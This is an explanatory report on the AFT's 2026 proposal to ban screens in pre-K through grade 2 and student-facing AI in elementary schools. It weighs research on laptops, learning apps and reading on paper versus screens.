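# The American Federation of Teachers' May 2026 call to end screen use in the early grades

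## What the union asked for, and the terms needed to judge it

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. On 27 May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for an end to screen use from prekindergarten through second grade, when most children are between four and eight years old. The demand covered online tests as well as lessons, and was the first item in a ten-point plan that she presented at the National Press Club in Washington. It goes against a practice that has spread since the 2010s, when many schools began handing out laptops. Many school systems now issue a device to every student, including some who are only five.

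Among US teachers' unions, only the National Education Association, with 2.8 million members, is larger than the AFT. The AFT had about 1.8 million members when Weingarten spoke, and AFT (2026) gave the total as 1.875 million in July, the highest in the union's history. Many members, including university staff, government employees and nurses, do not teach young children or do not teach at all. Weingarten once taught social studies and civics at a Brooklyn high school and has led the union since 2008. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reported that delegates elected her to a tenth two-year term in July 2026. The AFT can bargain over contracts, lobby and campaign, but it does not set classroom rules.

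### The wording of the demand

In the text of the speech, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, Weingarten (2026) asked for "No screens (including online assessments)" from prekindergarten through second grade, with exceptions only for a "compelling reason". Weingarten's one example of such a reason was to support a student with special needs most effectively.

The second point of the plan concerns artificial intelligence and also applies to higher grades. Weingarten wanted no student-facing AI in elementary schools, meaning chatbots, AI tutors or other AI tools that children use themselves. Elementary school in the US usually runs from kindergarten through fifth grade. Under the plan, a fifth grader could write a story on a laptop but could not ask a chatbot to comment on it, while a second grader could do neither. Older students would use AI only under an educator's supervision, and nobody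 under 16 would have access to "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships.

News reports often conflated the two bans. The body of Sparks (2026), *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, correctly described the screen ban as covering all screen use below grade 3, but the headline extended it to all of elementary school. The union's summary of the plan, AFT's *Devices Down. Eyes Up. Hands-On* (2026), labels the screen ban "Pre-K – Grade 2" and the AI ban "Elementary".

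Accounts of the proposal also tended to leave out the exception. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026) described a "complete ban on screens" in those grades. AFT's own press release for the speech, *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*, had also presented the ban without the exception. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported both the grades and the exception.

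Weingarten assured the audience that she was not calling for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire" (Chromebooks are the inexpensive laptops that many schools buy). Jones and Beam (2026), in *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan*, accepted this and described a cautious approach, well short of a technological blackout. That seems fair for the plan as a whole, since students from third grade up would keep their laptops, but a six-year-old would be allowed no screen time without a compelling reason.

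In July the union's convention made the demand official policy and changed the exception. Delegates approved AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the resolution of 18 July, which commits the union to advocate for no screens in the early grades "except where necessary to support students with disabilities or other compelling educational needs". This is arguably stricter, because the screen must be necessary, whereas in May it would have been enough that it served a disabled child better than the alternatives. May's "compelling reason" might also have been administrative, such as a test that exists only online, which is harder to count as a child's educational need.

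### The other eight points

The rest of the plan mostly covers other issues. Weingarten asked for project-based and career-connected learning in every grade, with school accountability systems to match; a solid foundation in literacy, numeracy and civics; attention to the well-being of students and their families; adequate school funding; and a "tech tax" on large technology companies. She also asked for protection of educators' intellectual property and academic freedom, a say for educators in classroom technology, and a safety and privacy standard for companies that sell AI to schools. AFT (2026) announced an agreement with Microsoft on that standard in September. Finally, she called for an independent research consortium, which bears directly on the screen demand.

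The consortium would study what works in education, including how screens and AI affect students, and would take no money from the industries whose products it examined. Weingarten argued that it makes no sense for 50 states or 13,000 school districts each to work out "how much and what type of screen time is appropriate" at different ages. In Weingarten's account, the federal government should do this, but the Trump administration had gutted the Education Department's research arm and was withholding $289 million that Congress had appropriated for education research. The money might instead come from a pool of public and philanthropic funds. Jones and Beam pointed out that without federal or industry money, it is unclear who would pay for the consortium.

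This request is in some tension with the first point of the plan. Weingarten wanted researchers to find out how much screen time suits each age, but had already answered zero for children up to second grade. The two positions are compatible if schools should keep a product away from small children until someone has shown that it helps them, and her description of classroom technology as a "huge experiment on kids" suggests she thinks so. Readers who place the burden of proof on those proposing the ban, rather than on those who favor the technology, will want the research first.

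### What the wording leaves open

Neither Weingarten nor the convention delegates defined a screen. A teacher who projects a picture book on the wall is using one, and so is a class that watches a three-minute film about frogs. The union's largest complaint is about children alone with devices, so the projector could stay on that reading, but the phrase "no screens" does not make the distinction. The AFT's New York affiliate, New York State United Teachers, did make it. Shortly after the speech, its board called for an end to one-to-one device use, in which each child has a device to work on, through second grade. Yonkers Times' *NYSUT calls for limits on screen time, student-facing AI in schools* describes an exception for documented needs, "such as translation or special education services". Speaking no English is not a disability, and the national text leaves unclear whether a first grader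 who arrives speaking none could use a translation app.

It is also unclear who decides what counts as compelling. It could be the teacher, the principal, the parents, or the team that plans a disabled child's schooling. Weingarten's sixth point would have educators make "classroom-based decisions about technology integration", which suggests the teacher, but a ban is meant to take most such decisions away from teachers. Homework is another gap, since a reading app assigned for the evening is schoolwork on a screen but is used outside the classroom.

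The union left unclear who should carry out its demand. Weingarten called public education "a state and local responsibility" and said the vision could become real in every district in every state, but she also complained about the lack of federal law. In July the delegates resolved only to "advocate", without naming anyone who should act. The difference matters for tests, because a school district can put away its tablets on its own, but where a state requires an online reading test in first grade, only the state can bring back paper. The district and state rules that followed had to settle such points one by one.

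### Effect sizes, trials and pooled results

Much of the evidence for and against classroom devices is reported as effect sizes, which put results from different tests on one scale. Suppose 100 second graders practice reading with an app, another 100 practice with printed books, and all 200 then take the same test. The app group averages 52 points and the book group 50. Whether two points is a lot depends on how spread out children's scores usually are, which the standard deviation measures. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, about two thirds of children score within 10 points of the average, and the effect size is 0.20. With a standard deviation of 20, the same two points would give an effect size of only 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.20 means that the middle child in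 the app group would outscore about 58 percent of the book group, compared with 50 percent if the effect size were zero.

None of this explains why the groups differ. If teachers had given the app to their keenest readers, the gap may have existed before anybody opened it. In a randomized trial, researchers assign children, classes or whole schools to groups by lot, so that the groups start out alike on average, not only in family income and reading ability but also in things nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance could easily produce, the treatment is the likely cause. Such trials are no longer rare in education. Matthew Kraft, a researcher at Brown University, examined nearly 750 of them, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Each trial tests only the comparison its designers chose, so a trial of tablets against worksheets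 doesn't show how tablets compare with a teacher reading aloud.

Many researchers still judge effect sizes by the labels that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, with 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, objected that Cohen based these labels on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates, and that effects they make look small are large for real school programs. In randomized trials of education programs in high-income countries, the median effect on learning was 0.10, according to the Center for Global Development. Kraft therefore suggested calling an effect small if it is under 0.05, medium from 0.05 to 0.20, and large from 0.20 up. The Shanker Institute's *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research* calls these thresholds useful though "inevitably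 a bit subjective". An effect of 0.15 is medium by Kraft's thresholds, so critics who dismiss a gain of that size from a reading app as trivial are using the wrong standard, as are defenders of classroom laptops who dismiss an equal loss.

A meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones, which tend to be larger. If one trial with 2,000 children has an effect of 0.05 and another with 200 children has an effect of 0.30, the plain average is 0.175, but the average weighted by the number of children is about 0.07. Pooling reduces the influence of chance results in single studies, but it can also hide differences that matter, for instance when a few trials with kindergartners are averaged with many trials with teenagers. It also cannot recover results that were never published. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters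 Most*, found that 36 percent of effect sizes from randomized trials in education were below 0.05, and suspected that many more failures had gone unpublished.

### Test scores, and why they cannot settle the cause

States were not randomly assigned to buy laptops, so the national evidence is a correlation, which means that two things changed together, in this case the number of devices in schools and scores on national tests. Devices could have lowered scores, but schools with falling scores could also have bought software in the hope of catching up, or something else, like the pandemic, could have affected both. Weingarten relied on one such correlation, an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath of state test scores before and after the spread of digital tools, and conceded in the speech that "Correlation is not causation". *Tapping the Brakes on Devices* (Weingarten, 2026),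 an essay published that fall, includes the same caveat.

These scores come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students, including fourth and eighth graders. The results cover the nation, the states and some urban districts. NAEP does not produce results for individual students or schools, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide to the test, so the published averages cannot show whether the children who used devices most were the ones who fell behind.

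In fourth-grade mathematics the average score was 241 in 2019, 236 in 2022 and 237 in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 500. *Interpreting NAEP Results* (2025), a guide from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the test, marks both earlier scores as significantly different from the 2024 score. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which students were selected, but their cause remains open. Most of the children who took the test in 2024 were in kindergarten when the pandemic closed schools in the spring of 2020, and the closures may have affected them more than tablets did.

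Advocates of all kinds have overlooked this. Education Week (2013) collected examples, including a group that linked above-average NAEP scores in Charlotte and Austin to the fact that neither city had to bargain with a teachers' union. The AFT would hardly accept that inference, and the same objection applies to inferences about laptops. *Literacy Policy and NAEP*, from the Shanker Institute, says that people who simply look at NAEP results and then argue about causes are "really just guessing". The institute is named after Al Shanker, who led the AFT from 1974 to 1997.

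NAEP is also limited for judging this demand because it does not test children in the early grades. Even in the separate long-term trend version, the youngest students in the 2025 round were nine, according to NCES's *Interpreting NAEP Long-Term Trend Results*.

### What the evidence has to separate

The children's age is therefore one thing to check in every study. A finding about eighth graders who drift from an assignment to a video site may have little bearing on a five-year-old learning to form letters. Younger children might be more vulnerable to screens, or they might be at less risk because they use them for less time and under closer supervision.

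Another question is whether the trouble lies in the device or in its software. Better programs will not help much if the tablet itself gets in the way of learning, by distracting children or replacing handwriting, but they are the remedy if the trouble is that most programs are bad. The American Psychological Association leans toward blaming the software. Meltzer (2026), in *The American Psychological Association has entered the chat*, reported that the association found too many apps made to be fun without promoting learning, and that it asked for higher standards of evidence rather than bans or strict limits on screen time.

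Studies of screen time often count hours spent at home in front of a television or a parent's phone. Those hours may well be harmful, but a school rule does not apply to them, and twenty minutes of on-screen phonics practice beside a teacher is a different activity from an evening of cartoons. Evidence about screen use at home supports a ban at school only if screens themselves cause the harm, or if school use adds to a total that is already too high.

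Evidence that devices harm children is different from evidence that they fail to help, and people on both sides tend to blur the two. An effect size near zero means that children learned about as much with the device as without it. More than a third of the results in Kraft's data were near zero or below. Such a result is a good reason to stop paying for devices but a weaker reason to forbid them. Its meaning also depends on what the comparison group did. If the children without tablets spent the time on worksheets, an effect of zero means that the tablet was no worse than a worksheet. Both groups might have learned more if a teacher had taught them during that time.

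## From 2002: laptops and tablets enter classrooms, and trials measure their effect

US schools began to try one-to-one programs in the late 1990s, and in 2002 Maine became the first state to launch one statewide. By that fall it had distributed 17,000 Apple laptops to seventh graders in 243 middle schools, according to *The U.S. spent $30 billion to ditch textbooks for laptops and tablets* (Rogelberg, 2026). Angus King, then the governor, wanted to give more children easy access to the internet so they could immerse themselves in information. The program was for twelve-year-olds who could already read, and at first it did not include the early grades.

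By 2016 Maine had handed out 66,000 laptops and tablets. A year later, Rogelberg reports, the state's test scores were no better than when the program began, and Paul LePage, by then governor, called the program a "massive failure". Flat scores don't show that it failed, because nobody knows how Maine's scores would have changed without the devices, but they are evidence against any promise of a visible jump.

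Other states and districts followed in the 2010s. Schools bought more than 23 million laptops, tablets and Chromebooks in 2013 and 2014 alone, according to *One-to-One Laptop Initiatives Boost Student Scores, Researchers Find* (Doran and Herold, 2016). State tests were moving from paper to computers in the same years, which gave districts another reason to buy devices, although federally required tests start only in third grade. Fortune (2026) reported that education made up 60 percent of the worldwide Chromebook market in 2025.

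Sponsors promised more personalized lessons, better technology skills, and more complex and creative work, according to Doran and Herold. Korbey (2025), in *The Practice Problem*, recalls the hope that games would make practicing phonics or multiplication tables more fun and more efficient. Of these ideas, practice games come closest to what a first grader does in school and to how schools were already using computers. In a 2009 federal survey cited by Doran and Herold, classroom technology was used far more often to practice basic skills than to design or create anything.

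Tablets gave the youngest children a device they could use. Kim and Gilbert (2021) pointed out in *Measures Matter* that a touchscreen does not require the fine motor skills that a keyboard and mouse do. For example, a four-year-old who struggles to double-click can tap a picture.

### A laptop for every child in rural Peru

The best test of hardware alone comes from Peru. In 2005 a team at the MIT Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child, a program to give children aged 6 to 12 in the world's poorest regions a cheap, sturdy laptop of their own. The foundation behind it promised "collaborative, joyful, self-empowered learning". Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, noted that its website offered little about the teacher's role or how to fit the laptops into ordinary lessons. Each laptop was supposed to cost $100 but came closer to $200, when Peru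 was spending about $438 a year on each primary school student. Peru still took 902,000 of them, more than any other country.

Cristia and colleagues randomly assigned rural primary schools and compared 209 that received laptops in 2009 with 110 that did not. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per student and the others had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of students in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26 percent in the others. The difference between the groups' average scores in math and language was almost zero, at 0.003 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from about −0.1 to 0.1, so the trial could not exclude a modest gain or loss. In the journal version, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) reported on 318 schools and again found no effect on either subject.

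The trial did produce one encouraging result. Children in the laptop schools scored an average of 0.11 standard deviations higher on three tests of general mental skills (abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed), a lead equal to roughly five months of normal development. A gap that large would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred if the laptops had no effect, so the result was worth checking.

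Fifteen months may also be too short for teachers to learn how to teach with a new machine. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) examined a different set of 531 schools from the same program, which had also been assigned by lot to receive laptops or not. Its main measure of school performance was the national exam for second graders, who in Peru are usually seven or eight. The study is unusually relevant to the AFT's demand because few large experiments with devices test children that young.

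The exam results cover every year from 2009 to 2016. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), the working paper that preceded the journal article, found slightly negative effects that chance could explain, and ruled out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in math and 0.03 in reading. Even a gain of 0.05 would be at the upper edge of what Kraft calls small. Children took the exam after having a laptop for at most about two school years. By 2016 the schools had had laptops for seven, but the later results were no better than the earlier ones. The advantage in general mental skills did not reappear either.

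The comparison had some flaws. From 2011 the government also gave some laptops to the other schools, which had 0.4 per student by 2019, while machines in the original schools broke or went missing. The share of schools that gave the exam also fell, to 39 percent in 2016. But the results held for the earlier years, when the gap in access was widest, and a school's participation in the exam was unrelated to whether it had received laptops.

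Some results suggested harm. The share of students who moved up a grade each year was about 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools than in the others, where it was 86.9 percent. The working paper also reported that fewer students finished primary and secondary school on time. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), a later summary by Cueto and colleagues for the Cato Institute, put the drop in on-time primary completion at 2.1 percentage points but described the estimate as too imprecise to rule out no effect. They found no effect on whether students eventually finished school or enrolled in a university. Peru provides strong evidence that the laptops did not help second graders with reading and math, but the evidence that they did damage is weak.

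### Why a laptop need not change a lesson

A laptop can raise a second grader's reading score only if someone chooses a reading activity on it, the child spends time on that activity, and the activity teaches more than whatever it replaced. In Peru, the first of these seldom happened. The government had loaded 39 applications onto the laptops, including a word processor, a calculator, a paint program, puzzles and tools for making music. Cristia and colleagues found that the software had no direct link to the math and language curriculum, and that teachers had no clear instructions on which activity to use for which goal. The computers' logs showed a good deal of word processing, games, music and recording.

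Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training, but when Cueto and colleagues surveyed 140 schools in 2013, only about 63 percent of teachers in the laptop schools reported any training in the machines, compared with 28 percent in the other schools. Teachers in the laptop schools were no better at operating the laptops, ordinary computers or the internet. Although the program provided a computer for every child, they reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the other schools, or less than ten minutes a day. Teachers in the other schools already used them for 3.7 hours a week.

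The children did get better at operating that particular laptop, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and they used it more for entertainment. The laptops came with some 200 electronic books, in communities where only about a quarter of the children without laptops had more than five books at home. Cristia and colleagues found no sign that the books changed how much children read.

American kindergartens differ from the Peruvian schools, which mostly had no internet, while a US district that buys tablets usually buys reading and math programs to go with them. Internet access may itself affect learning. Cueto and colleagues cite research by Lakdawala and others, who found that second-grade scores in Peruvian schools rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations in the five years after the schools went online. Internet access was not randomly assigned, so something else about those schools may explain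 the rise. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*, trials of school technology in developing countries have found positive, null and negative effects. Cueto and colleagues write that the positive effects often come from programs that children use after school, with extra hours of guided learning. In those cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the extra hours.

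### One-to-one programs in American schools

Research from richer countries on one-to-one programs, which give every student a laptop, has found better results, though there is less of it than its reputation suggests. Binbin Zheng of Michigan State University and her colleagues reviewed 96 articles and dissertations from 2001 to 2015 and found only 10 rigorous enough to pool. Doran and Herold report that the average effect was 0.16 standard deviations. By subject, it was 0.15 in English, 0.17 in math, 0.20 in writing and 0.25 in science, where only two studies had usable results. The effect in reading was 0.12, which could be due to chance.

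By Kraft's thresholds, the effects for writing and science are large, and the others, including the overall average, are medium. Horvath, the neuroscientist whose analysis Weingarten cited, treats positive effects of this size as evidence against the technology. Zheng called the effects "small but noteworthy" and said they were noticeably smaller than those of small classes or individual tutoring. She also warned that handing out laptops would not automatically raise achievement. Elliot Soloway, a computer scientist who had studied classroom technology for decades, called the work definitive and predicted that schools would use it to justify giving every student a laptop.

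The pooled result rests on only ten studies, most of them American, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How beneficial are 'one-to-one' laptop programs in schools?* Zheng's group also looked at dozens of other studies and found more writing, project work and enthusiasm among students with laptops, but these findings came largely from observation, surveys and interviews. The pooled result covers only laptops, and the researchers said it does not extend to tablets. A kindergarten that bought iPads because of that result was relying on research about a different device, and probably about older children.

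The school district of Mooresville, North Carolina, became a model for many others. From 2008 it gave a laptop to every student from fourth grade up and trained teachers to build lessons around the laptops. The Hechinger Report found that the district's test scores did not begin to outpace those of neighboring counties until 2012, and that by 2013 it had lost its advantage in reading and kept only a modest one in math. Hull, one of the researchers who studied the district, attributed the delay to teachers' early resistance and the time it took to train them. This fits what happened in Peru, where most teachers got little useful training and no gain ever came. But Mooresville is one district that chose to buy laptops, and the youngest students who received them were nine or ten.

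### Software for children from three to nine

The experiments closest to the AFT's age span tested programs rather than devices. Earlier reviews had combined all ages. One from 2012, which Best Evidence (2021) summarizes, estimated an effect size of 0.16 for technology on reading from kindergarten through twelfth grade, and 0.11 for the supplementary practice programs that most schools used. Better studies tended to find smaller effects.

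Kim, Gilbert and two colleagues pooled 36 studies, 33 of them randomized trials, of apps that teach reading or math to children from preschool through third grade. They left out electronic books and reference apps. Thirty-one of the studies each tested children in a single grade between preschool and second grade, so the collection matches the ages covered by the union's call well. The typical program ran for about three months, with 32 sessions of about 21 minutes each.

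On average, children who used an app ended up 0.31 standard deviations ahead of those who did not. The figure was 0.35 for literacy and 0.29 for math, a difference that chance could explain. These are large effects by Kraft's standard, and Kim and Gilbert noted that they resemble those of tutoring. But Kim and Gilbert also estimated that the true effects varied widely between apps, with a standard deviation of 0.26, nearly as large as the average. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one app in eight leaves children behind the comparison group.

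Much of the variation comes from what the tests measured. Education researchers call a skill constrained if there is a small, fixed amount to learn, as with letter names or counting, and unconstrained if there is no natural end to it, as with vocabulary, reading comprehension or solving math problems. Most children eventually master the constrained skills. An app can drill the 26 letters in a few weeks, but not everything a child needs to know to understand a story.

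Who wrote the test matters even more. Suppose an app teaches forty words about the weather. The researchers might test children on those forty words, which the other children never practiced, while a standardized vocabulary test might include two of them. The app could show a large effect on the first test and almost none on the second. Neither test is wrong, but a parent who hears that an app improves vocabulary probably expects the broader improvement that a standardized test measures.

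Holding the other factors at their averages, Kim and Gilbert predicted an effect of 0.31 for constrained skills and 0.14 for unconstrained ones, 0.43 on researchers' own tests and 0.17 on standardized ones, and 0.35 for preschoolers and 0.17 for children from kindergarten through third grade. These pairs understate how much the answer depends on the combination. Their final model treats the three factors as adding up, so its coefficients also give a prediction for each combination:

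| Children and skill | Researchers' own test | Standardized test |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool, constrained skill | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Preschool, unconstrained skill | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Kindergarten to grade 3, constrained skill | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Kindergarten to grade 3, unconstrained skill | 0.27 | −0.02 |

Each coefficient has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.15, so the last figure indicates no detectable effect rather than harm. The table partly explains why people who cite the same research disagree. A company that sells a letter-sounds game to preschools can cite the top row, but a first-grade teacher who wants children to understand what they read has little reason to expect help from the programs in these studies.

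There is some reason to doubt the preschool advantage. The two largest effects in the collection, 1.07 and 0.94, both come from preschool studies of one math program, Math Shelf. Only six of the 36 studies had more than 350 children. One was the Math Shelf study with the effect of 0.94. The other five had effects between −0.06 and 0.10, with an average of about 0.03 when weighted by number of children. One of these five tested a bedtime math app that parents used with first graders at home, and the rest took place in schools. Kim and Gilbert thought the overall average held up well when they added the studies one at a time, from large to small. They also estimated that unpublished failures might lower it from 0.30 to 0.20, which would still be a useful gain.

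In 10 of the 36 studies, the comparison group used an app that taught something else, and in 24 they had their usual lessons. The effects were about equally large in both cases, which suggests that children gained from practicing the skill rather than from the excitement of using a tablet. This does not show whether a teacher with letter cards would have achieved as much. The studies also did not measure attention or social development, so they cannot rule out harm to either.

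Silverman, Keane and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of educational technology interventions on literacy in elementary school*, found the same pattern when they pooled a larger collection of 119 studies. These covered children from kindergarten through fifth grade, and included electronic books and videos as well as practice programs. The effect on decoding, which means turning printed letters into words, was 0.33 on all tests and still 0.23 on standardized ones. The effect on language comprehension was 0.30 on all tests but 0.12 on standardized ones, and for reading comprehension the figures were 0.23 and 0.14. The effects on writing were the largest, at 0.81 and 0.34, but only a handful of studies measured it.

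Silverman explains in Spector (2024), *New study explores what makes digital learning products more – or less – effective*, that decoding is easier to teach and progress shows up sooner because there are only so many letters, sounds and combinations to learn. Most products on the market also focus on decoding. Some features that help sell software, such as pop-up questions and clickable definitions, did not improve harder skills such as reading comprehension. Decoding programs tended to work better in studies with many children from poor families, which matters for a ban that would apply to everyone. But the collection of studies includes students up to about age eleven and no preschoolers, so its averages fit the AFT's age span less closely than Kim and Gilbert's do.

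The newest pooled evidence appeared four months after Weingarten's speech. In *Measures Still Matter*, Gilbert, Young and Kim (2026) repeated the app study with six more years of research, covering 141 studies of children aged 3 to 9, almost four times as many as before. The average effect rose to 0.40. Effects were again larger for constrained skills and on researchers' own tests. This time, they were smaller in randomized trials and larger studies, which supports the suspicion that the average overstates the effect of the typical app. Gilbert and colleagues found strong evidence that apps can be useful tools, but limited evidence that they work at scale or that the gains last.

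Few of the studies that Silverman's group collected checked on children months or years later. This weakens the case for apps because the strongest results are for skills that nearly all children acquire anyway. A four-year-old who knows 20 letters in March is ahead of a classmate who knows 12, but by the end of first grade both will probably know all 26. The early lead will then be gone, unless it made reading easier in the meantime.

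Even so, the research is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens in themselves stop young children from learning. In dozens of randomized trials, four- to eight-year-olds used tablets or computers for short sessions, and on average they learned more of what the programs taught than children who did not use them. A defender of the ban could reply that the trials tested unusually good software, and Kim and Gilbert partly agree. They wrote that their results are unlikely to hold for untested apps that ignore research on learning. A 2018 study they cite put the number of educational apps available to school leaders at more than 2,500. Even among the good apps, few encouraged any interaction between child and adult, which matters to the union.

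### Practice time outside the trials

In a trial, someone makes sure that children use the program, which happens less reliably in ordinary schools. In 2022, Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and exercises, published a study of 99 school districts. It found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for students who used the organization's math program for the recommended 30 minutes a week. Korbey reports that Laurence Holt, an adviser at the XQ Institute, found that only 4.7 percent of students had met that recommendation.

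Suppose a district gives all 1,000 of its students access to the program, and they take a math test with a standard deviation of 10 points. At 4.7 percent, 47 students practice enough, and each gains 2.6 points. If the other 953 gain nothing, the average gain across the district is about 0.12 points, or 0.012 standard deviations. That is less than a twentieth of the effect for the students who practiced enough, and it would move the middle student past about 5 in every 1,000 classmates. If the other students gained a tenth as much as those who practiced enough, the district's effect would still be under 0.04 standard deviations, which is small even by Kraft's low thresholds.

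The true figure may be lower still, because the 47 weren't chosen at random. Students who practice every week are likely to be more motivated, or to have parents or teachers who push them, and that may account for some of their 2.6 points. In a similar study of Zearn, a math program for kindergarten through eighth grade, the students who used it as intended were more often white or Asian and from richer neighborhoods. Kristen Huff of Curriculum Associates, which makes the widely used program i-Ready, told Korbey that the students furthest behind often don't use such programs because teachers help them in small groups instead. That may well be right for those children, but it makes the remaining users look better by comparison.

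Young children seem to practice more regularly. According to the company, about 60 percent of students in the early grades met i-Ready's recommended time in math, against about 40 percent in middle school. The most likely reason is that a first-grade teacher decides when the tablets come out, whereas a thirteen-year-old with a laptop can do something else. If an effect of 0.26 applied to the 60 percent who met the recommended time, the average for all children in the early grades would be 0.16 rather than 0.01. Jonathan Regino, who supervises math teaching in a small Pennsylvania district, found that second graders were the only students there who benefited from IXL, another practice program. Older students had noticed that the questions repeated, and took screenshots of the answers. One district's internal data prove little, but they suggest that accounts of bored teenagers may not apply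 to seven-year-olds.

Records of everyday use are still discouraging. Kim and Gilbert cite an analysis of 258 apps and more than 390,000 students, in which time spent on the apps had almost no correlation with achievement (0.01 in math and 0.00 in English). The apps may still have helped, because if teachers assign extra practice to struggling students, the benefit of the practice and those students' low scores can cancel out.

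Education Week (2023) reports that in trials of apps for young children, neither the number of sessions, nor their length, nor the duration of the study predicted how well an app worked. But nearly all of these children practiced for hours, often with a researcher watching, so the trials don't show what happens when students barely log in. They also provide little evidence about heavy use. The sessions in Kim and Gilbert's collection add up to roughly 11 hours over three months, or a little under an hour a week, and the longest single sessions lasted 50 minutes. The gains they measured support letting a kindergartner practice letter sounds on a tablet for twenty minutes, but not keeping the tablet on all morning.

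## Experiments on paper, screens and handwriting with young children

In her May speech, Weingarten pointed to research showing that less technology can lead to better results. She said people learn more when they read in print instead of on a screen and when they take notes by hand on paper, but she named no studies. Researchers have tested both claims many times, but mostly on university students, whereas the AFT's demand concerns children who are still learning to read.

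The trials of reading and math software compare children who use a program with children who do not. In the experiments on paper and screens, all the children get the same story or the same letters, and ideally only the medium differs. These experiments come closer to showing whether the screen itself hinders learning.

### Reading the same text in print and on a screen

In a typical experiment, half the participants read a text on paper and the other half read it on a screen, then everyone answers the same questions about it. Sometimes each participant reads one text on paper and another on a screen, so researchers can compare each reader's two scores. A negative effect size in this research means readers understood more on paper.

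Two early meta-analyses, by Pablo Delgado and colleagues in 2018 and by Virginia Clinton in 2019, found that people understand texts slightly less well on a screen than on paper. The difference was larger for informational texts than for stories. Both analyses relied mainly on adults. Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper* that 36 of the results in Delgado's analysis came from undergraduates and only 8 from students in grades 1 to 6. Clinton had 26 samples of adults and 7 of children. Neither analysis showed that the effect depended on age, but with so few children, they could have missed a considerable difference.

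Salmerón's group pooled 49 studies of handheld tablets and e-readers. Readers scored slightly lower on these devices than on paper, with an effect size of −0.11 in studies that compared separate groups and −0.10 in studies in which each person read in both formats. At −0.11, the median device reader would outscore about 46 percent of paper readers, compared with 50 percent if the format made no difference. Only 6 of the 40 comparisons between separate groups involved primary school students, and 21 involved undergraduates. Participants had to be able to read on their own, which rules out most children in prekindergarten and kindergarten.

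One popular explanation, the shallowing hypothesis, is that people who are used to skimming messages and posts also skim longer texts on a screen. If so, teenagers should lose more than small children, who have had less time to form the habit. The results are mixed. In some analyses by Salmerón and colleagues, undergraduates did lose more than schoolchildren. But in Öztop and Nayci's 2021 meta-analysis of studies with Turkish texts, the effect was −0.84 in fourth grade and about −0.40 in fifth and sixth, although the difference between grades could be due to chance. A result for undergraduates is therefore a poor guide to six-year-olds, who might lose more or less than adults.

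### Picture books for children from one to eight

*A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper Versus Screen* (Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus, 2021) provides the pooled evidence closest to the AFT's age span. It combines 39 studies, with 1,812 children aged one to eight, that compared a paper book with a digital version of the same story. Researchers tested comprehension by asking the children about the plot, having them retell the story or having them put pictures of its events in order. Most of the studies tested four- and five-year-olds, and only three, with 44 children between them, included anyone over seven. The analysis therefore covers prekindergarten and kindergarten well but includes very little evidence on second grade.

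Across all kinds of digital books, the average effect on comprehension was −0.07, which chance could explain. But digital books differ greatly from one another. Some only show the pages and play a recording of the text. Others respond to touch, like *Elmo Goes to the Doctor*, in which a child can tap each character in the waiting room to find out why that character has come. Furenes and colleagues therefore also looked at different kinds of books and different settings:

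| Digital book compared with a paper book | Studies | Effect on story comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Adds at most a recorded voice or highlighted text | 10 | −0.22 |
| Adds interactive features that support the story | 8 | 0.17 |
| Adds such features and a dictionary | 3 | −0.20 |
| Any kind, at school | 9 | −0.28 |
| Any kind, at home | 5 | 0.08 |
| Any kind, in a laboratory | 12 | 0.06 |

The result for the plainest digital books is good support for Weingarten's claim. When the paper and digital versions were nearly alike, children understood the story better on paper. The middle-scoring child with a digital book would outscore about 41 percent of the children with paper, and the margin of error for the difference, from −0.36 to −0.08, excludes zero. The largest study in the collection tested 200 children aged three to five. It found almost no difference in how much of the story they recalled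 (−0.02) but a clearer one in how well they put its events in order (−0.26). Furenes and colleagues think this is because swiping, tapping and looking for something to tap use up some of children's limited attention, leaving less for the story.

However, the two versions were rarely exactly alike. Most of the digital books had a recorded voice, so the comparison is probably partly between a recording and a live reader. The screen was the only difference in just five of the 39 studies. Four of these measured comprehension, with effects of −0.38, −0.24, −0.22 and 0.03. Three favor paper, but one of those tested only 11 children.

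The result reversed in favor of digital books when their features supported the story. Tapping a door to hear it creak, or a character to hear more about what is happening, directs the child back to the plot. The advantage over paper may be tiny, since the margin of error ran from 0.01 to 0.32. It disappeared when the book also offered a dictionary, although that finding rests on three studies and could be due to chance. A child who stops to learn what "cub" means has to return their attention to the story. Earlier experiments cited by Furenes and colleagues suggest that games inside story apps distract children in a similar way.

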